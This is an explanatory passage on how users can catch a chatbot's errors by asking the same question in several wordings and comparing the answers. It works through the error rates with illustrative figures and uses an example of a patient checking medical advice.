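Users can also look for fragile questions by asking the same thing in several ways and comparing the answers. Suppose that 12% of questions are fragile, that the model fails on a third of the wordings of each, and that it gets everything else right. A single wording then gives a wrong answer 4% of the time. With three wordings, the answers disagree on about 8% of the questions. If the user finds the right answer to those, the only errors left are on the roughly 0.4% of questions where the model made the same mistake all three times. Taking the majority answer instead leaves about 3% wrong.

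Asking each question in three wordings takes three times as many requests, and someone has to write the rewordings and settle any disagreements between the answers. Software can write the rewordings, but it may change the question. Comparison works best when the answers are short, since two letters of application will differ even if both are good. The method can't detect an error that the model makes in every wording. If all of the 4% were errors of that kind, the three answers would agree every time, and the user would trust the wrong ones more than before.

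Users who check every answer also catch those errors, without needing to know where the model fails. But if checking takes as long as doing the task, the model saves no time, and people can check only what they know or can look up.

A patient who can't check a chatbot's advice can still ask about the same symptoms three times in different words. If one reply recommends rest and another an ambulance, she knows not to rely on either and can call a doctor. Some of these calls will be unnecessary. Replies that all recommend rest may also all be wrong, for example if she has a haemorrhage.
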